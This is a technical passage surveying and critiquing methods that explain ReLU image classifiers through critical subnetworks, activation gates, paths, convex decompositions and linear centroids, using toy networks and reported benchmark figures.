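In their ResNet-101 examples, the most critical channels for one photograph of a panda's face responded to panda faces, to eyes and ears, and to black dots. When the group also included photographs of whole pandas, the most critical channels included one for the black-and-white body. An expert who helped design the tool had asked for group datapaths because the datapath of a single photograph may not represent the class. But the group's datapath misdescribes the photograph of the face, which shows no body.

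### Transferring a subnetwork between images

In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023) train a second network to select the units. It receives the outputs of all the ReLU layers for an image and returns a 1 or a 0 for each unit. It learns to select few units while keeping the original network's output. By design, it selects units in early layers using information from late layers, which reflect the class most clearly.

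The subnetworks for images of one class overlap more with this method than with earlier ones. But the second network could recognise the class from the late layers and return nearly the same list of units for every image in that class, no matter how differently the original network processed them. A large overlap may therefore reflect how the second network works more than how the original network does.

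For the transfer test, Lin and colleagues sampled a class's images and kept the units selected for more than a set share of them. They then ran images of the same class through these units alone. The complete AlexNet classified 77.46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The class subnetworks classified 100% correctly, whether the sample contained 60% or 10% of the class's images. Subnetworks from Wang and colleagues' method also reached 100% if the multipliers started at random values instead of 1.

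Lin and colleagues suggest that the subnetworks do better because they leave out noisy units. But a faithful subnetwork should repeat the network's mistakes, and these correct all of them. The test also uses the correct label, because it runs each image through the subnetwork selected for that image's class. A subnetwork that classified every input as a cat would therefore get every cat right. Ruling this out requires running images of dogs through the cat subnetwork. Yu and colleagues did this kind of check when they measured false acceptances, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

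On ImageNet, transfer mostly failed. Accuracy was almost zero for every method once a unit had to be selected for more than 30% of a class's images to be kept in AlexNet, or 40% in VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. The units that many images of a class shared were therefore far from enough to classify those images. This is evidence against a common core, but the networks were unusual. To save computing time, Lin and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and trained the networks on ImageNet's validation set, which they also used for testing. Both networks classified over 99.9% of these photographs correctly. A network that has memorised its images may process them less alike than one that has learned their common features.

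### Switching on units that were off

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) object, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, to the assumption behind all these searches that a small set of units must be important if it keeps the output. A unit that is off for an image outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to that image's score. But when a search deletes the units that were keeping it off, it can switch on and help restore the score.

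A network with four hidden units is enough to show this. The first layer has units $h_1$ and $h_2$, the second has $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 2h_1)$, and the class score is $u + v$. Suppose an image gives both first-layer units a value of 3.

| | Complete network | After deleting $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $u$ | 3 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0 | 3 |
| Class score | 3 | 3 |

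In the complete network, the whole score comes through $h_1$ and $u$, while $v$ is off and $h_2$ has no effect. The subnetwork made up of $h_2$ and $v$ still gives exactly the same score. A search based only on the output therefore has no basis for choosing between this subnetwork and the one made up of $h_1$ and $u$.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad search to show that this can happen in a full-sized network. At each step, it computes every unit's relevance as the absolute value of the unit's activity times the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit. It then deletes the unit with the lowest relevance above zero. Units that are off have zero relevance, so the search skips them, and some switch on as it deletes others.

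Several searches on VGG-16 used 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the units that the bad search kept had been off in the complete network. With Wang and colleagues' routing method, the figure was about 8% when the multipliers started at 1. Random starting values led that search further from the units that were originally active.

The 69% shows what the objective allows, but no one would normally use a search that protects inactive units. The 8% is the fairer measure of routing as Wang and colleagues practise it. Over nine tenths of the selected units were active in that case, and Khakzar and colleagues accept that these subnetworks still roughly contain the critical units, which they attribute to the starting values. However, Khakzar and colleagues describe one multiplier per neuron, while Wang and colleagues use one per channel. A channel is inactive only if its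 filter responds nowhere in the image, so the share of inactive channels in the original method could well differ from 8%.

### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to measure each unit's contribution in the complete network and keep the units with the largest contributions. Their simpler measure is the same product that the bad search uses:

$$c_j = \left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

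Here $a_j$ is the unit's activity and $s$ is the class score. They calculate the product only once, before deleting anything, so a unit that is off always gets a value of zero. Their other measure scales a layer's activity from zero to its actual value in 50 steps and averages the gradient along the way. The contributions within a layer add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with that layer set to zero, so units in different layers can be compared.

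In the small example, $h_1$ and $u$ each have a contribution of 3, and $h_2$ and $v$ have none, so the method finds the units that produced the score. But Khakzar and colleagues introduce the product as an estimate of how much the score would change if the unit were deleted, and deleting $h_1$ doesn't change the score, because $v$ then produces it instead. The gradient is computed with the gates fixed, so the product is better at showing what produced the score than at predicting the effect of a deletion.

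The formula excludes inactive units, so their absence isn't evidence for the method. Khakzar and colleagues tested the method through heat maps. They held all unselected units at their values for the image, so that no gate changed, and calculated the gradient through the selected units only. In the strictest test, they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the network stays accurate, the map has missed the pixels that matter.

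| Heat map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the complete network | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Gradient through units selected by the simpler measure | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Gradient through units selected by the averaged measure | 0.574 | 0.099 |

The figures summarise accuracy over different amounts of removed pixels, so lower is better. Selecting units by contribution clearly improves on the plain gradient and does about as well as Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation maps. This supports the claim that the selected units respond to informative parts of each image. The evidence about the units themselves is indirect, because the retrained networks may use different units.

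### Optimising an image through part of the network

Khakzar and colleagues also used feature visualisation to "decode" a subnetwork. They deleted everything outside it and optimised an image to maximise the class score, using the standard methods for avoiding noise. In their main example, a photograph of figs, optimisation through the complete network produced general features of the class. When they kept only the units that the photograph had activated, the result looked somewhat like the photograph.

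They then kept just 2% of the units. When they selected these by contribution, the image showed the figs without the rest of the scene. When they used searches that only had to keep the output, the image looked like noise, except when routing had started with all multipliers at 1. They also examined the top unit that each method selected in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. The contribution measures selected a unit for the bird's eye, and routing started at 1 selected one for feathers. The other searches selected units unrelated to the bird.

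The test exposes a subnetwork that keeps the score but is unrelated to the picture. It also matters for class-level explanations, because the units active for one photograph evidently carry a good deal of information about that photograph, not just about its class. Some of that information may just be layout, since which units are active also depends on where things were in the photograph. Khakzar and colleagues judged the images by eye and didn't decode a subnetwork selected for a whole class.

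### Equal accuracy with different units

Lin and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same VGG-11, which classified 99.92% of its small ImageNet photographs correctly. The table combines three of their measurements. The ranges in the last column cover seven settings for subnetwork size.

| How the units are selected | Overlap within a class | Accuracy with only these units | Accuracy without these units |
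|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activity | 8.1% | 96.5% | 0.1–81.7% |
| Contribution, simpler measure | 15.0% | 99.9% | 0.5–0.7% |
| Contribution, averaged measure | 17.5% | 99.9% | 0.5–0.7% |
| Routing started at 1 | 27.4% | 99.95% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Routing started at random | 7.3% | 99.9% | 88.3–89.3% |
| Second network | 58.0% | 99.7% | 0.1–0.2% |

Five of the six methods keep over 99% of the accuracy, but the subnetworks they find for images of the same class overlap by anywhere from 7% to 58%. For routing, changing only the starting values lowers the overlap from 27% to 7%. A statement such as "images of a class share most of their subnetwork" is therefore incomplete without the method used. The overlap percentages are also hard to interpret, because randomly selected units score 0.00% when some should overlap by chance.

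The problem is clearest when routing starts at random. The selected units are enough for almost perfect accuracy, but so are most of the units that remain after those are removed. A subnetwork must keep the class score to explain it, but keeping the score isn't sufficient, because several different sets of units can do so.

For the other methods, accuracy falls below 1% after removal, except in some settings of the largest-activity method. The comparison has no control with the same number of units removed at random, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from losing those particular units and how much from losing so many.

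### What a convincing test would involve

A researcher who claims a subnetwork explains a class should select it on some images and test it on others. The subnetwork should give new images of the class about the same score as the complete network does, including images the network misclassifies, and it should give images of other classes their usual low scores. Removing the subnetwork should lower the score much more than removing the same number of random units from the same layers. Herdt and Otero Baguer's 2025 test with joined crops didn't include removal.

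Retention and removal tests can both mislead if other units switch on. In the small example, removing $h_1$ leaves the score at 3, which would wrongly suggest that the network hadn't used it. Researchers should count the newly active units or repeat the test with every gate held at its original value. With the gates held, keeping only $h_2$ and $v$ gives 0, keeping only $h_1$ and $u$ gives 3, and removing $h_1$ gives 0. The test with held gates measures how much of the original score came through the selected units. It doesn't show what the altered network would do by itself, so the ordinary test is still useful.

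Researchers could test whether a class needs one explanation or several by selecting a subnetwork for each image and running it on every other image of the class. If one explanation covers the class, each subnetwork should keep the class score about equally well on all the images. If the class needs several, each subnetwork should keep the score within its own group of images and lose it on the others. For example, a subnetwork selected for a tench seen from the side would lose the score for a tench in an angler's hands. If each subnetwork keeps the score only for its own image, even when researchers select channels instead of single units to allow for differences in layout, neither kind of class-level explanation would describe what the network used. Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

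## Whether differences between activation patterns carry information or noise

Two photographs of the same class usually differ in many gates. If most of these differences are noise, a single explanation may still describe the class, but if the network uses them, that explanation leaves something out. Some experiments have separated the gates from the rest of the network to see how much the gates can do alone, while other work tries to smooth away the least reliable gates.

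### Classifying photographs from their gates alone

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, ran the ImageNet validation photographs through eight trained networks. For each photograph, they recorded which ReLUs were on and which position each max-pooling block selected. They then kept these ReLU states and selections fixed and reran the network on three other inputs (all zeros, all ones and random noise), so the photograph could influence the result only through the fixed states and selections. The table gives the share of photographs that four of the networks classified correctly.

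| Network | Photograph | Zeros | Ones | Noise | Zeros, with ReLUs also active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.8% | 57.5% | 52.7% | 29.0% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 25.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 30.4% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 61.2% | 55.9% | 35.6% | 75.9% |

Replacing the photograph with zeros lowered accuracy by 11 to 20 percentage points in all eight networks. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The last column gives the results when a unit passed on its value only if its recorded gate was on and its new input was positive. Accuracy then almost returned to normal.

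The zeros test measures how well the network classifies by its constants alone. On region $r$ the class score is $w_r^\top x + b_r$, and holding the gates keeps the network on this affine function. An input of zeros removes the first term and leaves only $b_r$. An input of noise $n$ gives $w_r^\top n + b_r$, so the scores change randomly, which probably explains the lower accuracy. The result of the zeros test therefore depends on the network having biases or similar constants. The four-pixel network has none, so it would score every image at 0 in this test, although its gates completely determine its effective weights.

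Han and colleagues also replaced the outputs of one layer at a time with ones and zeros, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy stayed above chance whichever layer they changed, including the first.

These results are strong evidence that activation patterns carry information about the class, but they don't show that differences within a class do. If all terriers shared one pattern and all churches another, the gates would identify the class perfectly, yet there would be no differences within it. A more direct test would run each photograph with gates taken from another photograph of its class, but Han and colleagues held fixed only each photograph's own gates. In the four-pixel network, A scores 3 with its own gates, −3 with B's and 0 with C's, so the differences between these three images' patterns clearly matter.

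The zeros test also can't separate reliable gates from unreliable ones. Take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which has one input:

| Input | True score | Second gate | Score from the gates and an input of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | off | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | on | 1 |

The second unit is barely on at 1.01 and contributes almost nothing to the true score. When the input is zero, the same gate passes the whole bias, which determines the result. The test can therefore depend heavily on a gate that has little effect on the original computation.

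### The score as a linear model over paths

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, start from the sum over paths and sort its factors into two lists with one entry per path. The path features $\phi(x)$ combine the pixel value at the start of each path with the gates along it. The path values $v$ are the products of the weights. The class score is then an inner product:

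$$s(x) = \langle \phi(x), v\rangle = \sum_{p} \phi_p(x)\,v_p$$

The image affects only $\phi(x)$, so the network is a linear model with a fixed set of weights, $v$, for each class.

We can also compare two images by the inner product of their path features. A path contributes only if it is active for both images. A and (0,1,3,2) both use the "right minus left" unit at pixels 2 and 3, so they share two active paths, and the inner product is 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 9. A, B and C belong to the same class, but no two of them share an active path, so the inner product of any two is 0.

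In a deep network, two images can share most of their active gates but few of their active paths. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) points out that if two images share a fraction $\mu$ of their active gates in each layer, the fraction of active paths they share shrinks exponentially with depth. With 15 gated layers, as in VGG-16, images that share 90% of their active gates in every layer would share about $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of their active paths.

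### Training the gates and the weights separately

To find out what the gates contribute, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built gated networks, each made of two networks of the same shape that receive the same image. The feature network determines the gates. The value network has its own weights but uses the feature network's gates instead of ReLUs, and it produces the class scores.

They compared several arrangements. In one, the feature network had fixed random weights. In another, it was a copy of a trained ReLU network, and the value network learned from random initial weights. In a third, both networks learned together, with gates softened slightly so that training could adjust them. The table shows the best test accuracy from each run, averaged over five runs.

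| Network and data | Random gates | Gates from a trained network, new weights | Both learned together | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional with global average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 80.3% |

In the last row, copying the gates closed 12.6 of the 13.2 points between random gates and the ordinary network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the information a ReLU network learns. For the opposite experiment in *Deep Gated Networks*, they adjusted only the gates and reached 56% accuracy. They don't name the dataset beside that figure, but it must be CIFAR-10, because their other dataset had only two classes, so guessing would have scored nearly as high.

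The conclusion is stronger than the results. Weights trained on random gates reached 67% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST, so much of the task can be learned without useful gates. The copied gates also depend on the trained weights of the feature network, which has to process each new image before the value network can classify it. The experiment shows that the weights' effect on the gates matters more than the weights' particular values along the paths. Like the zeros test, it measures whether the network predicts the right class, which it can do for two terriers even if their gates don't differ in any useful way.

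One smaller experiment suggests that images of a class share activation patterns. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a fully connected network to tell handwritten fours from sevens. For the 200 images they followed, the similarities between path features fitted the labels better as training went on. The number of active paths that two images share therefore came to depend more on whether they show the same digit.

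### How the gradient can jump while the score stays put

Satkiewicz argues that many gate differences are noise, at least as far as the gradient is concerned. Suppose an image $x$ lies on the border between two linear regions of a network without biases, with effective weights $w_a$ on one side and $w_b$ on the other. The score is continuous, so both affine functions must give the same value at the border:

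$$w_a^\top x = w_b^\top x \quad\Rightarrow\quad (w_a - w_b)^\top x = 0$$

The change in the effective weights is therefore orthogonal to the image, but it can have any length. Training mostly optimizes the network's scores, and this change hardly affects the scores of images near the border, so training barely penalizes a large change.

Satkiewicz includes biases by adding an extra input that always equals 1. With biases, the extended weights and the extended image satisfy the equation, while the pixel part alone gives

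$$(w_a - w_b)^\top x = b_b - b_a$$

and need not be exactly orthogonal to the image.

The four-pixel network shows how large the jump can be. Take (0,0,2,2), a version of A with less contrast, and change the last pixel slightly:

| Image | Score | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,2,1.99) | 2.01 | (0,−1,2,−1) |
| (0,0,2,2.01) | 2.01 | (0,−1,0,1) |

The third pixel's weight drops from 2 to 0 and the fourth's rises from −1 to 1, although the score is the same. The difference between the two sets of weights is (0,0,2,−2), which is orthogonal to (0,0,2,2). Someone comparing the two heat maps would think the network treats these nearly identical images quite differently.

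However, a direction that adds nothing to one image's score can still affect the scores of other images. Adding (0,0,1,−1) to (0,0,2,2) gives (0,0,3,1), which scores 5, and subtracting it gives (0,0,1,3), which scores 3. Both scores are higher than the original 2 because the network responds to an edge between the last two pixels. The jump in the weights is therefore information about how the network would treat other members of the class, even though it is noise in an explanation of why (0,0,2,2) scored 2.

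### Softening the gates

Satkiewicz's remedy is to let a unit count in the explanation according to how strongly it is on. The network first processes the image with its ordinary gates, which gives the usual score and the input $z$ of every ReLU. Then, only when calculating the gradient backward from the score to the pixels, he replaces each gate with

$$\gamma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/0.3}}$$

| Input to the ReLU | −1 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
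|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softened gate | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

If $\Gamma_\ell(x)$ is the diagonal matrix of softened gates in layer $\ell$ and $y$ holds the final weights for the class, the result is one number per pixel:

$$v_\Gamma(x)^\top = y^\top\,\Gamma_L(x)\,W_L \cdots \Gamma_1(x)\,W_1$$

Satkiewicz calls this an excitation pullback. A path's weight is the product of its softened gates, so a path through ten units that are all barely on has a weight of only about 0.001. A path interrupted by a single weak unit regains part of its weight. He softens max pooling in the same way, by spreading the gradient over the values in each block.

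| Image | Effective weights | Excitation pullback |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,2,1.99) | (0,−1,2,−1) | (0,−1.00,1.01,−0.02) |
| (0,0,2,2.01) | (0,−1,0,1) | (0,−1.00,0.98,0.02) |
| A = (0,0,3,3) | (0,−1,1,0) | (0,−1.00,1.00,0) |
| B = (3,3,0,0) | (0,1,−1,0) | (0,1.00,−1.00,0) |
| C = (0,3,3,3) | (−1,1,0,0) | (−1.00,1.00,0,0) |

The two nearly identical images now have nearly identical explanations, both similar to A's. The explanations for A, B and C still differ as much as before, because the units that separate them are either strongly on or strongly off. Softening removes the differences between neighbouring regions that come from weak units but keeps the differences between parts of a class that use different strong units.

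Satkiewicz tested the method on three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, VGG-11 with batch normalisation, and DenseNet-121. He took photographs of a tench, a cassette player, a church, a garbage truck and a golf ball, and computed the pullback of each photograph for all five classes and for "ostrich". He also changed each photograph in up to ten steps along the pullback for a class. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the pullbacks showed recognisable features of both the photograph and the chosen class. These features were similar across the three networks. Satkiewicz used a constant of 0.3, but values between about 0.15 and 0.5 also worked well. Good pictures were harder to get with a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, and he thinks this may be because the ReLU inputs are distributed differently.

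All this evidence is visual. Satkiewicz reports no test in which removing the highlighted pixels lowers the score, and a picture can resemble an ostrich without matching what the network computes. He notes that also using the softened gates to compute the score could change the prediction, so the pullback describes a slightly different function from the network's own. His results make it plausible that weak gates hide a more regular structure, but they don't measure how much of the network's computation that structure accounts for.

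### The path stability hypothesis

To explain why the pullbacks look meaningful, Satkiewicz proposes the path stability hypothesis. It states that from early in training, each training image $x$ has a set of paths $\pi(x)$ that meets three conditions:

- The network's scores correlate strongly with the scores computed from the paths in $\pi(x)$ alone, using the network's current weights.
- The paths that are active for $x$ largely coincide with $\pi(x)$, even as individual gates keep flipping.
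- The softened gates of the trained network give each path a weight roughly proportional to its place in $\pi(x)$, which is 1 for a member and 0 otherwise.

If the hypothesis holds, the network is close to a simpler model with path weights $\omega$:

$$s_\pi(x) = \sum_p \pi_p(x)\,x_{p_0}\,\omega_p$$

where $x_{p_0}$ is the pixel at the start of path $p$. The excitation pullback then points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of this model, which would make it a faithful explanation.

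Satkiewicz regards the hypothesis mainly as a way of looking at networks and expects it to hold only in part. He describes his contributions as preliminary and partly speculative. The conditions require a "strong" match, but the threshold for "strong" can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1 depending on context. A suitable $\pi$ also always exists if "early" can mean shortly before training ends, so the claim is informative only if the paths settle much sooner.

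Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments give some indication of when that might be. They copied the gates of a convolutional network at different points in its training and trained new weights on them. Gates from epoch 10 led to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and accuracy kept rising with later gates, reaching 79.4% with those from epoch 60. Useful gates therefore form early but keep improving for a long time. The second condition is also demanding, because small differences between gates in each layer greatly reduce the share of common paths in a deep network. If $\pi(x)$ were an ordinary activation pattern with as many active gates as the current one, VGG-11, which has ten gated layers, would have to match it in about 93% of the active gates in every layer to share half of the active paths. Satkiewicz considers it too naive to expect the gates themselves to become fixed, because the gradient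 is noisy and gates are limited in how well they can pick out individual paths. He therefore allows $\pi(x)$ to be a more general set of paths.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the paths are stable over training time, and the set $\pi(x)$ still changes from image to image. In the four-pixel network, which is not trained any further, the gates for a given image never change, yet A, B and C use different paths. The model over paths has fixed weights $\omega$ for each class, but turning it into a picture requires choosing the paths for a particular image, and each choice can give a different picture. One picture per class would follow only if $\pi(x)$ were the same for all images of the class, which is a separate claim.

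### Splitting the network into two convex functions

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, offer another way to separate what is fixed from what the image selects. They write a trained ReLU network as the difference between two functions, $s = g - h$. Both are convex, meaning that their value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of their values at those inputs. Both are also monotone, so raising an input never lowers them. The method rests on the identity

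$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$$

Each weight matrix first becomes a difference of two matrices without negative entries, $W = W^+ - W^-$. Each layer then keeps two lists of values, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference equals the layer's original output:

$$z^+ = W^+a^+ + W^-a^-, \qquad z^- = W^-a^+ + W^+a^-$$

The new lists are $\max(z^+,z^-)$ and $z^-$. Repeating this up to the class score gives $g$ and $h$. For the four-pixel network, they are

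$$g(x) = 2\max(x_1,x_2) + 2\max(x_2,x_3) + 2\max(x_3,x_4), \qquad h(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

A gives 12 − 9 = 3 and flat grey gives 9 − 9 = 0, as they should.

If we treat biases as an extra input, each of the two functions equals the largest inner product between the image and a fixed set of points. These points are the corners, or vertices, of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in the space of images:

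$$g(x) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{vertices}} p^\top x$$

Zimmermann and Loho interpret the vertices as prototypes that the network has learned. For the four-pixel network, $h$ has the single vertex (1,2,2,1), and $g$ has eight, because each of the three maxima can select either of two pixels. Subtracting the vertex of $h$ from the selected vertex of $g$ gives the effective weights:

| Image | Selected vertex of $g$ | Effective weights | Score |
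|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,3,2) | (0,2,4,0) | (−1,0,2,−1) | 4 |
| (3,2,0,1) | (2,2,0,2) | (1,0,−2,1) | 4 |

The nine vertices are the same for every image, and the image determines which one from each function applies. This describes the class score completely and exactly. It doesn't reduce to a single prototype, because the eight vertices of $g$ average to (1,2,2,1), and subtracting the vertex of $h$ leaves a template of zeros.

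In a deep network, the values and gradients of $g$ and $h$ become enormous, because nothing cancels when all weights are non-negative. Zimmermann and Loho therefore subtract part of the gradient at each layer, in an amount set by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the gradients of $g$ and $h$ exact, while $\alpha = 0.5$ turns them into multiples of the original network's gradient. Their prototype images for VGG-16's "dragonfly" score come from four photographs with $\alpha = 0.25$, so they show adjusted gradients and not the exact vertices.

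The adjustment greatly affects how well the heat maps locate objects. One of the paper's tests measures how often the highest-rated position in a heat map falls inside the object, using 566 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. For gradients of $g$ at a late layer of VGG-16, the rate was 40% with the exact gradients, 96% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and 90% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Random maps scored 46%. The exact prototypes therefore locate the object poorly, and the useful maps lie between them and the ordinary gradient.

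When Zimmermann and Loho combined the adjusted gradients with the layer's activity, the best maps for VGG-16 had their highest point inside the object 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the best established method. On ResNet-18, both scored 97%. Zimmermann and Loho also removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the class score fell, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. On this test, an established method did slightly better on VGG-16 (2.47 against 2.40, where higher is better) and clearly better on ResNet-18 (1.76 against 1.40). The split is mathematically exact, but these tests don't show that its prototypes explain photographs better than older heat maps do.

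### Directions among effective weights

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, summarise each linear region by one vector, its centroid. For any part of a network, the centroid is the sum of the gradients of all the part's outputs:

$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the matrix with one row of gradients per output, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. In a ReLU network, every image in a region has the same centroid. The hypothesis is that features the network uses correspond to directions among the centroids. If so, the directions are fixed, and the image determines the position along them.

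With a single output, the centroid is the list of effective weights. A's centroid is (0,−1,1,0) and B's is (0,1,−1,0), so they lie on opposite sides of zero on the same line. This line represents an edge between pixels 2 and 3, and the side shows which pixel is brighter. C's centroid, (−1,1,0,0), lies on a different line through zero, so the three images have three different explanations that lie on two lines.

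Two of Walker and colleagues' experiments used convolutional networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the centroids for photographs of two kinds of texture spread out along different directions. The other experiment bears more directly on whether gate differences are noise. The researchers coloured pictures of clothing in ten colours and trained a network to recognise the clothing, varying how strongly colour correlated with clothing type. A linear classifier trained on the network's activity could identify the colour even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but one trained on the network's centroids could do so only to the extent that colour was relevant.

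The gates alone determine the centroids of a trained ReLU network, so this result suggests that its gate differences reflect what the network uses more closely than its activity does. Part of the result has a simpler possible explanation, though. When every type of clothing has its own colour, the type identifies the colour, so the centroids may contain only the class. The weak performance when colour was random is more informative. Colour differences within a class evidently left little trace in the centroids that a linear classifier could detect.

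Summing over all outputs can also hide differences that matter. If we gave the four-pixel network a second class score, "flat", equal to minus the first, the two gradients would always cancel and every image would have the centroid (0,0,0,0). To explain one class, it is safer to use the gradient of that class's score alone. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the radius, the second quantity that defines each region's position. Their clearest heat maps come from averaging the centroids of inputs close to the photograph, which smooths over small jumps between regions much as softened gates do.

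### Whether a fixed object with many parts explains a class

These proposals all contain something that doesn't change within a class, and all of them leave a choice to the image:

| Description | Fixed for the class | Selected by the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over paths | the weight of every path | which paths are active |
| Stable paths | the weight of every path | the stable set of paths |
| Two convex functions | all vertices of both polytopes | one vertex from each |
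| Centroids | a set of directions | a position along them |

One objection to listing path weights is the length of the list. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's fully connected network for MNIST has four hidden layers of 128 units, which gives about 150,000 weights but 210 billion paths for one class score. The list of path weights is therefore about a million times longer than the list of weights it is computed from, and reading it would teach a person no more about the digit 7 than reading the weights would.

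A short rule can describe a very large object. If the row of pixels in the four-pixel network grew to 28, $g$ would have $2^{27}$ vertices, or about 134 million, but the description would still be "for each pair of neighbours, take the brighter pixel and count it twice". Someone who knew this rule could write down any vertex and predict which one an image selects. It would therefore be unreasonable to deny that the rule explains the class just because the polytope has so many vertices.

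Trained image classifiers lack such a rule. For VGG-16, the only known way to find out which vertex a photograph selects is to run the network, or an equivalent of it, on that photograph. If nearly every photograph lies in its own linear region, as work on region counts suggests, nearly every photograph may also select its own combination of vertices. The fixed object would then formally belong to the class, but in practice it would supply a separate explanation for nearly every photograph.

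Directions come closer to a useful middle ground, because a few of them could cover many regions. "Universal adversarial perturbations" (2016) gave some reason to expect this, since it found that the smallest changes that altered the class of different images lay near a low-dimensional subspace. Researchers could test this for a class by collecting the effective weights of the class score for many photographs, with and without softened gates, and measuring how many directions are needed to reproduce the scores of new photographs. If ten directions were enough, a person could inspect them, along with a record of how much each photograph uses each one. If the number kept growing with the number of photographs, the differences between activation patterns would carry information that a short list of directions could not capture.
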